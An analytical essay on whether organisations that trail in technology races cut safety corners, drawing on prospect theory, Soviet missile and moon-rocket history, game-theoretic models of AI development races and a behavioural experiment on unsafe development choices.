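Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders can gamble even when nobody has secret information. In their model, a group of supporters decides whether the leader stays, and each is more likely to back the leader if the war ends well. Suppose there are 25 supporters, the war's outcome is scored from 0 to 1, and each supporter backs the leader with a probability equal to that score. By their formula, a leader who is certain to get 0.3 stays in office about 16% of the time. Gambling on an even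 chance of 0.6 or 0 gives the same average outcome but raises the leader's chance of staying to about 35%. For a leader who is certain to get 0.7, gambling on an even chance of 1 or 0.4 lowers the chance of staying from 84% to 65%.

Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, as it did in April, but they also believed they would lose if the war continued unchanged. Since they refused to share power with the working classes, they thought they needed large gains from the war to avoid a revolution. British leaders expected to win and could reward workers with the vote instead. They knew about the submarine threat but still demanded peace terms they knew Germany would reject. Goemans and Fey claim only that their mechanism operated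 in this one important case, and it does seem to fit.

Companies have some of the same incentives to gamble as states facing defeat. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however much harm the company does. A chief executive whose board would replace them for finishing third may not fare much worse if the company finishes third after an accident. Whether they gamble would depend partly on whether they expect an accident to lead to lawsuits or prison.

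### How people treat losses

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a rival explanation, prospect theory, in 1979. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and take more risk when they see themselves as losing. Most people in their study preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses more on average.

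Like prospect theory, Goemans and Fey predict that leaders take risks when things go badly and are cautious when they go well, but for different reasons. The leaders in their model gamble to keep their jobs and would stop if their jobs were safe. Prospect theory predicts that even a leader with a secure job will gamble, provided the leader feels the loss.

Prospect theory doesn't always predict that people in a losing position will be reckless, because people also give small probabilities too much weight. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000, a choice similar to buying insurance. A developer that is far behind might give too much weight to both its small chance of winning and the small chance that a shortcut ends in disaster, so the theory doesn't predict whether it will cut safety corners.

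The laboratory findings are solid. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the original questions. The original results held for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons that the theory rests on, although some effects were weaker than in the 1979 study.

Applying these experimental findings to governments is harder. The participants made individual choices with stated odds, while governments decide in groups and rarely know the odds. The bigger problem is that nobody can directly observe the reference point against which leaders judge losses. The political scientist Taliaferro argues that great powers get stuck in costly conflicts in remote regions because senior officials refuse to accept losses of power or prestige. That is plausible, but a historian can nearly always find some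 loss that upset a leader. If the main evidence that a government felt it was losing is that it gambled, the theory can't be proved wrong.

### The rocket that exploded in 1960

The Soviet Union trailed the United States in long-range missiles and later fell behind in the race to the moon, so its record is a fair place to look for both kinds of gamble.

In October 1960 the Soviet Union's only missile able to reach the United States from Soviet territory was the R-7, the rocket that had launched Sputnik in 1957. *Unleashing hell*, in The Space Review, explains that crews had to load it with liquid oxygen before launch, a slow process that left it open to attack. The Americans had their own long-range missiles in service and far more bombers. That month the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the United Nations that his country was turning out rockets like sausages. He knew this was false,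 though many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

The new R-16 missile used propellants that could stay in its tanks for a few days, and Khrushchev was waiting for it anxiously, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. *Nedelin Disaster*, an account on another website, says Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet rocket forces, pushed the designers to hurry. The chief designer, Mikhail Yangel, reluctantly agreed to deliver the first one in September, before his team had solved all the missile's technical problems. Both men hoped to please Khrushchev with a launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

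On 23 October a propellant leak forced a day's delay. The commission in charge of the launch, which Nedelin chaired, ordered crews to repair the missile with its tanks full. About 200 people were still near the pad half an hour before the planned launch on 24 October, and Nedelin dismissed suggestions that he leave. Then a fault in the control system, which had no circuit to block stray commands, started the second-stage engine and set fire to the first stage below it. The explosion killed probably about 126 people, including Nedelin, though estimates range from 60 to 165. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

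The shortcut also caused delays. The R-16 first flew on 2 February 1961, more than three months after the accident, and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recorded that launch as a failure too. The accident also delayed the project to put the first person in space, which involved many of the same design organisations.

This was a rushed test by a country that knew it was behind, but it wasn't a long shot. Repairing a fuelled missile usually works and saves some time, but occasionally it kills everyone nearby. This fits the pattern in Anderson's ranking games, where competitors take such risks even when they are evenly matched. Khrushchev was also not close to losing power for lack of one missile. The deadline was an anniversary, so it would have been the same if the Americans had been behind.

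Pressure on subordinates may explain more. *Rulers and Generals* models generals who take risky gambles because a ruler who doubts their ability will fire them for refusing to attack. Yangel had something to prove, since this was his first long-range missile and he was competing with Sergei Korolev, who had designed the R-7. But there is little sign that Nedelin feared for his job.

### Missiles in Cuba

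By 1962 the Soviet Union had a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, while the Americans had well over a hundred that could reach the Soviet Union, plus missiles on submarines. Khrushchev knew this, and American officials had been saying so in public. He had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and that spring he decided to send some of them to Cuba, from where they could reach much of the United States. The plan included 40 launchers, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles within range of American cities, far sooner and more cheaply than building new long-range ones.

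Khrushchev kept the deployment secret, although Cuban leaders suggested announcing it. An American spy plane photographed the sites in October, before they were all ready, and the discovery caused more alarm than an announcement would have. Soviet forces on the island also had short-range nuclear weapons. These had no technical locks to stop local officers from firing them, so Moscow relied on orders to keep control.

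The danger was a shared disaster, since a nuclear war would have destroyed the Soviet Union too. Khrushchev backed down on 28 October, within two weeks of the discovery. In return the Americans promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove their missiles from Turkey. His colleagues forced him out two years later, and the Cuban affair was one of their many complaints against him.

Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba is the best Soviet example of a laggard risking everyone's safety to catch up. He also wanted to protect Cuba after an American-backed invasion failed there in April 1961, and historians still disagree about how much each motive mattered. The decision doesn't fit gambling for resurrection very well. Khrushchev could have narrowed the gap by waiting, and The Space Review puts the number of R-16 intercontinental missiles in service by 1965 at 202. He could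 also expect to survive a setback. When rivals tried to remove him in 1957, he sent them to minor posts instead of prison, and his colleagues later gave him a pension.

Prospect theory fits better, but mainly because the choice of reference point is so flexible. If the reference point is a secure communist Cuba, Khrushchev was trying to avoid a loss, and the theory predicts that he would take risks. If it is the existing missile gap, with the Soviet Union already behind, he was seeking a gain, and the theory predicts caution.

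### A moon rocket without a test stand

The Soviet government approved a crewed moon landing in 1964, three years after President Kennedy announced the American one. Its rocket, the N1, had 30 engines in its first stage, compared with five on the Saturn V. American engineers fired the Saturn V's whole first stage on the ground before flying it. To save money and time, Korolev, who was in charge of the N1, decided not to build a stand that could do this, though his deputy for testing objected. Most of the N1's engines had never been fired before launch, because they could run only once. Engineers test-fired two from each batch of six and, if those worked, installed the other four.

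The N1 flew four times without a crew between February 1969 and November 1972, and failed every time while the first stage was still running. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on the moon. The government stopped the programme in 1974.

Korolev gave up the test stand in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union still led in human spaceflight, so he did not do it because the country was behind. By the first launch, Soviet leaders knew they were behind, because American astronauts had orbited the moon two months earlier. A country that falls behind after making such a decision has less time to correct it.

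The missing stand was not the project's only problem. In *Fighting Each Other*, Siddiqi (2014) writes that it suffered from managerial deadlock, technical limits and shortages from the beginning. Many of the participants and historians he discusses returned to the feud between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines.

The N1's failures harmed almost only the Soviet programme. Even with a high chance of failure, it was a risk that a laggard could rationally take, because finishing second with a working rocket was worth little more to Soviet prestige than finishing second without one. The Cuban missile deployment is harder to justify this way.

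### Accidents on the winning side

Leaders had accidents too. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA was ahead by then. It had flown ten crews in its Gemini programme in 1965 and 1966, while no Soviet crew had flown since March 1965. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at above normal air pressure, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew couldn't get out in time. It hadn't classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. NASA was working towards Kennedy's deadline of the end of the decade, and its lead over the Soviet Union doesn't seem to have slowed it down. After the fire, it didn't fly another crew until October 1968.

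Three months after Apollo 1, the Soviet Union, then the trailing side, did much the same thing. Soviet officials launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 although every uncrewed test of the spacecraft had gone badly, and he died when his parachute failed. That may well have been more reckless than Apollo 1, but both programmes were hurried, so comparing them reveals little about how either would have behaved without a rival.

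Safety standards also differed between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* describes an American Titan I missile that blew up in California in December 1960, a few weeks after the R-16 explosion. Nobody was hurt, because the US Air Force limited who could be near fuelled rockets. Both countries were rushing to build missiles, and the Soviet Union's laxer rules could explain its higher death toll even if being behind had no effect.

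The race to put the first person in space is a better comparison, because the positions were reversed. In October 1960 the Soviet government, which was ahead, approved a crewed flight for that December. The R-16 explosion made that date unrealistic, and two failed test flights in December ruled out the next target, February 1961. In March 1961 engineers launched the first spacecraft of the final design, with a dog and a mannequin on board, before they had finished testing that design on the ground. The Americans were behind, but the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun persuaded NASA to add another uncrewed flight of its booster. This delayed the first astronaut's launch until May, after Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth on 12 April.

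So the leader hurried, while the laggard took the extra precaution. Once NASA led, it hurried too. In 1968 it sent the crew of Apollo 8 around the moon on only the third flight of the Saturn V, although the second had suffered engine failures. One reason was intelligence that a Soviet crew might soon make the same trip. A leader that fears losing its place may take the kind of risks expected of a laggard.

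### The retreats that nobody films

Some trailing states stopped. Britain cancelled its long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 and came to rely on American missiles. Sweden gave up its plans for a nuclear weapon during the 1960s. These decisions get much less attention than rocket explosions, so any list of famous cases will underrepresent states that stopped.

Suppose four of 20 trailing programmes gambled. Three gambles failed spectacularly, and the fourth worked, so people remember it as good judgement. The other 16 programmes carried on carefully or closed, and historians wrote about two of them. Someone who looked for well-known cases would find six and count three as gambles, which is half, when the true figure is one in five.

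Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. The Soviet government said Nedelin had died in a plane crash and didn't admit the truth until 1989. For about as long, it denied that it had tried to land people on the moon. Closed states may have taken other gambles that failed without outsiders hearing about them.

The Soviet cases show that a trailing government will sometimes accept terrible risks, including risks to everyone else, but they don't show how often this happens. To find out, historians would have to choose trailing programmes without looking at how they ended and compare them with programmes that were level or ahead. They would also need to count precautions, such as von Braun's extra test flight, which are easy to miss because no disaster followed.

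## The case that the danger peaks at a middle distance

The trailing states in these cases may have behaved differently partly because some were much further behind than others. *Safety Not Guaranteed* compares a technology race to a running race near its end. A runner who is far behind accepts defeat, and two runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if the judges would probably notice. The runner most tempted to take a shortcut can no longer win fairly but is close enough to win by cheating.

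If developers behave like this, the views that laggards give up and that laggards gamble are both partly right, and the most dangerous gap is somewhere in the middle. Formal models support this only under certain assumptions, and in the best-known model the danger is greatest when no developer is behind.

### Capability minus safety

Armstrong and colleagues model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety always builds the AI first. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. Each team again values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity.

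When every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two matter. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without the second team, the laggard, overtaking it. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can overtake by choosing slightly less than 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the laggard overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the laggard has to go down to 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2. The laggard then gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader chooses 0.4.

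The leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes full precautions, while a leader level with its rival takes none and disaster is certain. The danger therefore falls steadily as the gap grows, with no peak in the middle.

How often teams end up close together depends on how much their capabilities vary and how many teams there are. In the model's units, giving up all precautions is worth one unit of capability. If two teams' capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives an average disaster risk of 42%. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, skipping precautions matters less and the risk falls to 12%. With five teams over the same range, the risk rises to 27%, because the best team usually has a smaller lead over the second best.

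The claim that evenly matched teams always cause a disaster is hard to believe, and it comes from leaving out luck. If the slightest advantage in score decides the race, two evenly matched teams will keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until they have none left.

### A hostile laggard stays careless

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a two-state version of the same model, so the state with the lower score sometimes wins. As decisiveness increases without limit and luck disappears, the leader's safety approaches its level in the original model, and the laggard's safety approaches the leader's safety multiplied by (1 − enmity).

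Winning is worth as much to the laggard as its own safety level, while losing is worth the leader's safety level multiplied by 1 minus enmity. As long as winning is worth more, the laggard can gain by giving up a little more safety for a better chance of winning. It stops cutting safety when the two are worth the same. The size of the gap affects this only through the leader's choice of safety level, so once the leader is completely safe, falling further behind doesn't change the laggard's behaviour.

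| Gap | Leader's safety (enmity 0.5) | Laggard's safety (enmity 0.5) | Leader's safety (enmity 0.9) | Laggard's safety (enmity 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.10 |

A bitterly hostile developer three units behind has no real chance of winning, but it still works so carelessly that its technology would cause a disaster nine times out of ten. This is harmless only because the loser never deploys its technology.

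### When the loser's accidents count too

In real races, losers often deploy too. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a race can consist of many tests, any of which might go wrong, and that the United States had a failed satellite launch in December 1957 before it succeeded two months later. They therefore extend the model so that overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. The loser's weight ranges from zero, as in the original model, to one half.

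The effect can be large even if no developer changes its behaviour. For example, with a gap of 1 and enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety is 1 and the laggard's is 0.1. Weighting the two equally gives an overall safety of 0.55, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to 45%.

Behaviour also gets worse, because each state now gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. They argue that countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides since 1985 because each country keeps more of the benefit when it cuts sulphur. If states don't know how capable they are, then at an enmity of 0.9 and with equal weights, each chooses only 55% as much safety as it would if the loser's precautions didn't matter. When capabilities are public there is no simple formula, but in the paper's simulations the risk rises steadily with the loser's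 weight. If the race is also highly decisive, it can become extremely dangerous even at low enmity.

A laggard whose own accidents count, though, has a reason to be careful even if it is certain to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when each state knows only its own capability and enmity is below its maximum, the least capable states take more care and moderately capable states become the most dangerous.

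Their formulas give a similar pattern when capabilities are public. Suppose enmity is 0.9, the weights are equal, the leader is completely safe and decisiveness is at the higher of the two simulated levels. A laggard 1.1 units behind has a 27% chance of winning if it drops all precautions, which is worth 0.17 to it, compared with 0.10 for working safely and losing. At 1.3 units behind, the chance falls to 5% and the value to 0.07, so it does better to work safely. The laggard is therefore careless until it has almost no chance of winning, and then becomes careful. At an enmity of 1 it would have no reason to become careful, because it would consider the leader's victory as bad as a disaster.

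### Waiting, or using what you half understand

In the models so far, each state chooses its precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states can wait until they understand a technology better, but the leader may win while the laggard waits.

Each state is at knowledge level 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. In every period, each state either waits or deploys the technology. A state at level 2 can deploy fully, using the most powerful version it can build, or partially, using a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only a crude version, which is as likely to cause a disaster as full deployment at level 2. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and deploys it without risk. After each period, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

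A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy, the one using the more powerful version goes first. Losing the race reduces a state's payoff by the value of its enmity, and a disaster reduces it by 1.

In one example, the leader starts at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and enmity is 0.3. The crude version fails harmlessly half the time, and the most powerful level 2 version fails 5% of the time. Partial deployment carries a 5% risk of disaster, and in each period each state has a 25% chance of learning enough to move up. The states' choices depend on the risk of full deployment. If that risk is below about 17%, both deploy fully at once. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits while the leader deploys the weaker version. Above about 20%, the leader waits too.

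The last column of this table follows from the rules of the model:

| Disaster risk of one full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 17% |
| 18% | Deploys partially | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% |
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Deploy partially | 4% |

In the last row, the leader's reason for waiting is indirect, since the risk of partial deployment hasn't changed. Waiting gives the laggard time to catch up, but if it did, both states would deploy only the weaker version, so the leader would lose less than in the row above.

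Making the technology slightly safer can therefore make the race more dangerous. If researchers reduced the risk of full deployment from 18% to 16%, the chance of a disaster would almost double, because the laggard would stop waiting and the leader would stop holding back. This effect matters less between bitter rivals, who may deploy risky versions anyway. In a second example, where enmity is 0.6, the leader keeps deploying the weaker version even when full deployment is as risky as the model allows.

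### When catching up makes the race safer

A laggard that catches up understands the technology better, so it can do the same things with less risk. But it also has a better chance of winning, which may persuade it to deploy when it would otherwise have waited. Which effect is larger depends on whether the laggard was already deploying while it was behind.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the laggard deploys while still behind only if enmity is high and its crude version gives it a real chance. In that case, the race becomes safer when the laggard catches up. Otherwise the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. The proof assumes that partial deployment is fairly safe, that full deployment is moderately risky, and that knowledge grows either very slowly or very fast, but simulations show the same pattern under a wider range of conditions.

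When knowledge grows slowly, the laggard follows a rule of thumb. It multiplies its enmity by the chance that its crude version settles the race, by victory or disaster, and deploys if the result is greater than the difference in risk between full and partial deployment.

Suppose full deployment carries a risk of 11% and partial deployment 1%, as in one of the paper's illustrations, a difference of 0.10. If the crude version settles the race 14% of the time and enmity is 0.9, the product is about 0.13, which exceeds 0.10, so the laggard deploys. The chance that the race ends in disaster is about 41%. If the laggard caught up, both states would use the weaker version and the chance would be about 7%. At an enmity of 0.5, the product is 0.07, which is below 0.10, so the laggard waits. The chance of disaster is then about 7% whether or not it catches up.

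Helping a developer that is behind could make everyone safer, and so could helping the leader get so far ahead that the other developer stops trying. *Safety Not Guaranteed* mentions both possibilities but warns against relying on them, since reducing enmity may work better. In the model, higher enmity never makes a race safer.

The main model has only one size of gap before a state masters the technology, so its result doesn't depend on distance in the way the comparison with runners suggests. The model instead varies how well the laggard's crude version works. In an extension where even level 3 carries some risk, the gap can be one level or two. The two-level gap is the most dangerous when enmity is high and the crude version works well, and the safest when enmity is low or the crude version works poorly. The danger is therefore greatest when a laggard is far behind in understanding but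 still has something powerful enough to win with. That could describe an AI company that has obtained a strong model, perhaps by copying the leader's methods, without the leader's experience of what goes wrong.

### Gambling until it is time to quit

*Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that staying in the race costs states nothing, so they never have a reason to leave. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies races in which staying is expensive and leaving is permanent.

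Two competitors pay a running cost for as long as they stay in the race. Each can make steady progress or take a risky path with more variable results, which may be better or worse on average. At any moment, the leader has a fixed chance of completing the project and winning the prize. The follower must take the lead before it can win.

The follower always takes the risky path, however poor that path's average results, until the gap reaches a certain size, and then it quits. It has no reason to pay to stay in the race unless it gambles, because the gap would never change if both competitors made steady progress. The players in Cabral and Anderson's model gamble at any distance, but they aren't allowed to quit.

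A calculation using Liu's equations shows where the follower quits. Suppose the prize is worth 100, staying in costs 10 a year, and a leader takes two years on average to complete the project. The risky path yields the same average progress as the steady one, but a year's results have a standard deviation equal to one year of normal progress. If future money is discounted at 5% a year, the follower gambles until it is about 19 months behind, then quits. With a prize ten times as large, it stays until it is nearly four years behind. With the original prize and a risky path only a tenth as variable, the follower quits when it is about two months behind. As the variation shrinks to zero, the follower loses its reason to stay, and any lead makes it quit.

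The leader normally chooses the risky path over steady progress only if the risky path is much better on average. But when the follower is close to quitting, the leader takes that path even if it is only somewhat better. Its large lead protects it against a bad result, and a success would drive the follower out for good. Both competitors then gamble just before the race ends.

Liu's model doesn't include a shared disaster. If the risky path also endangered outsiders, a laggard would be a danger to them until it fell far enough behind to quit.

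### A leader that slows down and waits

Fudenberg and Koh reach almost the opposite conclusion in their September 2026 model of two AI firms, in which a follower that always races is not necessarily dangerous.

Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and it usually becomes more likely the further the leader goes. A pause above that level therefore leaves the danger in place until safety research catches up.

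When the risk is high enough, one equilibrium is called pacing. The follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader advances only as fast as safety research, or stops if it is already somewhat above the safe level. Once the firms are level, both advance at the speed of safety research. The leader gives up its lead but avoids a disaster in which it would lose everything. The follower has no reason to slow down, because a longer wait would make the leader less willing to hold back.

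Whether this happens depends on what a firm would lose by slowing down. Suppose a firm's profits grow by 20% a year while it races and shrink by 15% a year while its rival races, and safety research moves at half the speed of a racing firm. Profits then grow by 5% a year if both firms race and by 2.5% if both keep pace with safety research. If the chance of a disaster is the same at any point above the safe level, and is less than 2.5% a year, racing is worth the risk to both firms and they can't sustain the slower pace.

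If the rival will race whatever the leader does, slowing down reduces the leader's growth by 10 percentage points a year, so the leader keeps racing unless the annual risk is above 10%. When the risk is between 2.5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and two identical firms could end up in either, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples in this range, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

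The leader must also be close enough to the safe level for waiting to be worthwhile. If safety research is far behind, the leader races forever, even when the follower would have been willing to slow down after catching up. In that case, the gap between the leader and safety research matters most.

This argument assumes that the two firms are equally competent at safety. A follower below the safe level does no harm, even if it skips every test, because the leader has already reached that capability and the world knows how to handle it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, the follower is dangerous because it doesn't yet know what the leader knows.

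### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from two assumptions, which are who can cause a disaster and whether the laggard can leave. They produce very different behaviour from a laggard that has almost no chance of winning:

| Model | Who can cause a shared disaster | Can the laggard leave? | What a nearly hopeless laggard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with the laggard's safety from Emery-Xu and colleagues | Only the winner | No | Stays careless if hostile, but never deploys |
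| Emery-Xu and colleagues, extended | Both | No | Takes care, unless enmity is at its maximum |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Whoever deploys before mastering the technology | No, but it can wait | Waits |
| Liu | Nobody | Yes | Quits |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Only the more capable firm | It can pause, but saves nothing | Races at full speed |

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes an assumption that would remove the middle distance altogether. Two competitors decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human intellectual work. Whoever deploys second gets almost nothing. A disaster hurts both equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first. Tan concludes that even an enormous potential disaster would not make them wait, and that a worse disaster widens the range of conditions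 in which they deploy at an expected loss.

The logic applies to a laggard too. Suppose taking shortcuts raises its chance of winning from 2% to 20%, and a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. It takes the shortcuts however likely a disaster is, because holding back wouldn't prevent one. This assumes the rival is about to deploy something just as dangerous. If the rival is more careful, or would also wait, the laggard's restraint reduces the risk, and the size of the disaster matters again.

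The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster looks doubtful for AI. Companies well behind the leader release models that many people use, and they don't stop when a competitor reaches a goal first. The assumption makes more sense if the fear is that the first sufficiently powerful system will take control from people, because whoever builds it might stop anyone else from building another.

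Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a follower is harmless also seems to fit some dangers better than others. If a leader discovers that its model can be tricked into giving dangerous advice and publishes a fix, a follower can use the fix when it reaches the same point, but it still has to apply it. A model that can help a stranger break into a power station is dangerous in a careless company's hands even if a more careful company built something similar a year earlier. *Safety Not Guaranteed* seems closer to the truth for that kind of danger, although the states it models, unlike AI companies, can't run out of money.

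Even if a dangerous middle distance exists, these models don't show how many months behind it is. Nobody has fitted them to data on AI companies, and the answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. In the calculation from Liu's model, a laggard stops gambling anywhere from two months to nearly four years behind, depending on the size of the prize and how much the results of risky research vary.

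## Experiments on how people and language models behave when behind

The models make conflicting predictions about what a competitor with almost no hope of catching up does, so experiments with people are useful. Fernández Domingos and Han ran an online race in which pairs of participants played rival technology companies. They titled their paper with the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development, but their results support only a weaker claim.

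### A race for two pounds

In each round, both participants chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and the state of the race. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

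Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe development, whatever the rival did. Its drawback was the risk of a setback, which wiped out a player's earnings from the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine ran a 20% risk. Only winners and tied players faced the setback, so losers kept their small earnings from each round however often they had chosen Unsafe.

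The table shows what each player would earn on average if both always made the same choice, and how often participants actually chose Unsafe from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Points each, both always Safe | Points each, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At the two higher risk levels, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, although pairs that always chose Safe would have earned far more than pairs that never did. A single Unsafe choice is tempting because it beats a rival who always chooses Safe and, in a nine-round race, adds only a 10% risk even in the 90% group.

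Fernández Domingos and Han pre-registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected choices in the race to reflect how much risk each participant accepted in a separate gambling task, and this didn't hold either.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after participants didn't behave as the original model had predicted. This group chose Unsafe slightly more often than the others, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The groups aren't fully comparable, because the researchers recruited most of the 10% group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. However, nationality didn't clearly predict people's choices.

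### Did falling behind drive anything?

The claim in the title comes from exploratory analyses, which researchers decide on after seeing some of their results. Fernández Domingos and Han used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate how each choice depended on both players' previous moves and the gap between the players.

The rival's last move mattered more than the participant's position. For example, a participant who is level with the rival might have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe. If the rival had chosen Unsafe instead, that chance would rise to about 65%. Being a full step behind raises it only to about 57%, and only when both players have just chosen Safe.

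The estimated coefficient for position is -0.296 for each step of lead, with a p-value of 0.048. If position made no difference, chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 5% of the time. This analysis adjusts for each participant's first-round choice. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is -0.238 and the p-value is 0.113, which most researchers wouldn't consider statistically significant.

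The effect reverses after a participant has chosen Unsafe. The coefficients then imply that a participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level has about a 45% chance when a step behind. Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so this was the more common situation. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single average effect of position across all situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, but the result was not significant at the 5% level.

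Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because Unsafe development is faster, so people who prefer it tend to get ahead. This effect could hide a tendency for people to take more risk when they are behind.

The design of the game makes it hard to tell why participants who are behind choose Unsafe. Everyone starts level and progress involves no luck, so the gap is always half the difference between the two players' numbers of Unsafe choices. A participant can therefore be behind only if the rival has chosen Unsafe more often. Someone who then chooses Unsafe may be trying to catch up or may be retaliating. Even someone who has given up may choose Unsafe, because a player who is sure to lose faces no setback and earns about 3p more per round by doing so.

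Even the response to the rival's last move is less certain than it looks. The pre-registered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be generally more careless than others, gives a p-value of 0.057 for that response and 0.064 for position.

The experiment suggests that people often respond to an Unsafe move with one of their own, but it gives only weak evidence that being behind matters in itself, so the results don't support the paper's title. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the main findings are exploratory and don't isolate cause and effect. They also suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment didn't test the effect of doing so, because they kept that pressure the same in all three groups.

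### The model behind the game

The task comes from an evolutionary game theory model by Han and colleagues. Simulated teams race each other in pairs and tend to copy the strategies of teams that earn more. Some teams always work safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

Suppose the race is short, so the final prize is worth much more than any earnings along the way, and unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If both teams work safely, each wins half the prizes. If both work unsafely, they finish 1.5 times as many races in the same time, but lose their winnings whenever they have a setback. Both teams therefore do better working safely if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%.

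But safe teams also have to compete with unsafe ones. A safe team earns half a prize against another safe team and almost nothing against an unsafe one. Before accounting for setbacks, an unsafe team earns 1.5 prizes against a safe team and 0.75 against an unsafe one. If a team is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe team, working safely earns more only when the risk of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, teams learn to work unsafely even though everyone would be better off working safely.

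With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one team will cut corners and win. If the prize is far off, steady earnings matter more than speed, and safe work spreads at lower levels of risk.

If an unsafe team's disaster also wipes out some or all of its safe rival's earnings, the limits stay the same in short races, but unsafe work becomes more common in long ones. Teams copy whoever earns more, so when a disaster also cuts the safe team's earnings, others have less reason to copy the safe team. A laggard that considered its own losses from a shared disaster could instead decide to work more safely.

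No strategy in this model responds to the size of the gap, so the model doesn't predict how a laggard would behave. Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy, which starts with an Unsafe move and then copies the rival's last move, because many participants seemed to play that way. When teams closely copy successful teams, this version predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, and almost none at 90%.

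At 90%, the best response to a rival who always chooses Unsafe is a losing strategy. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind but never faces a setback, and earns about 17 points on average, compared with about 7 for a player who chooses Unsafe from the start and ties.

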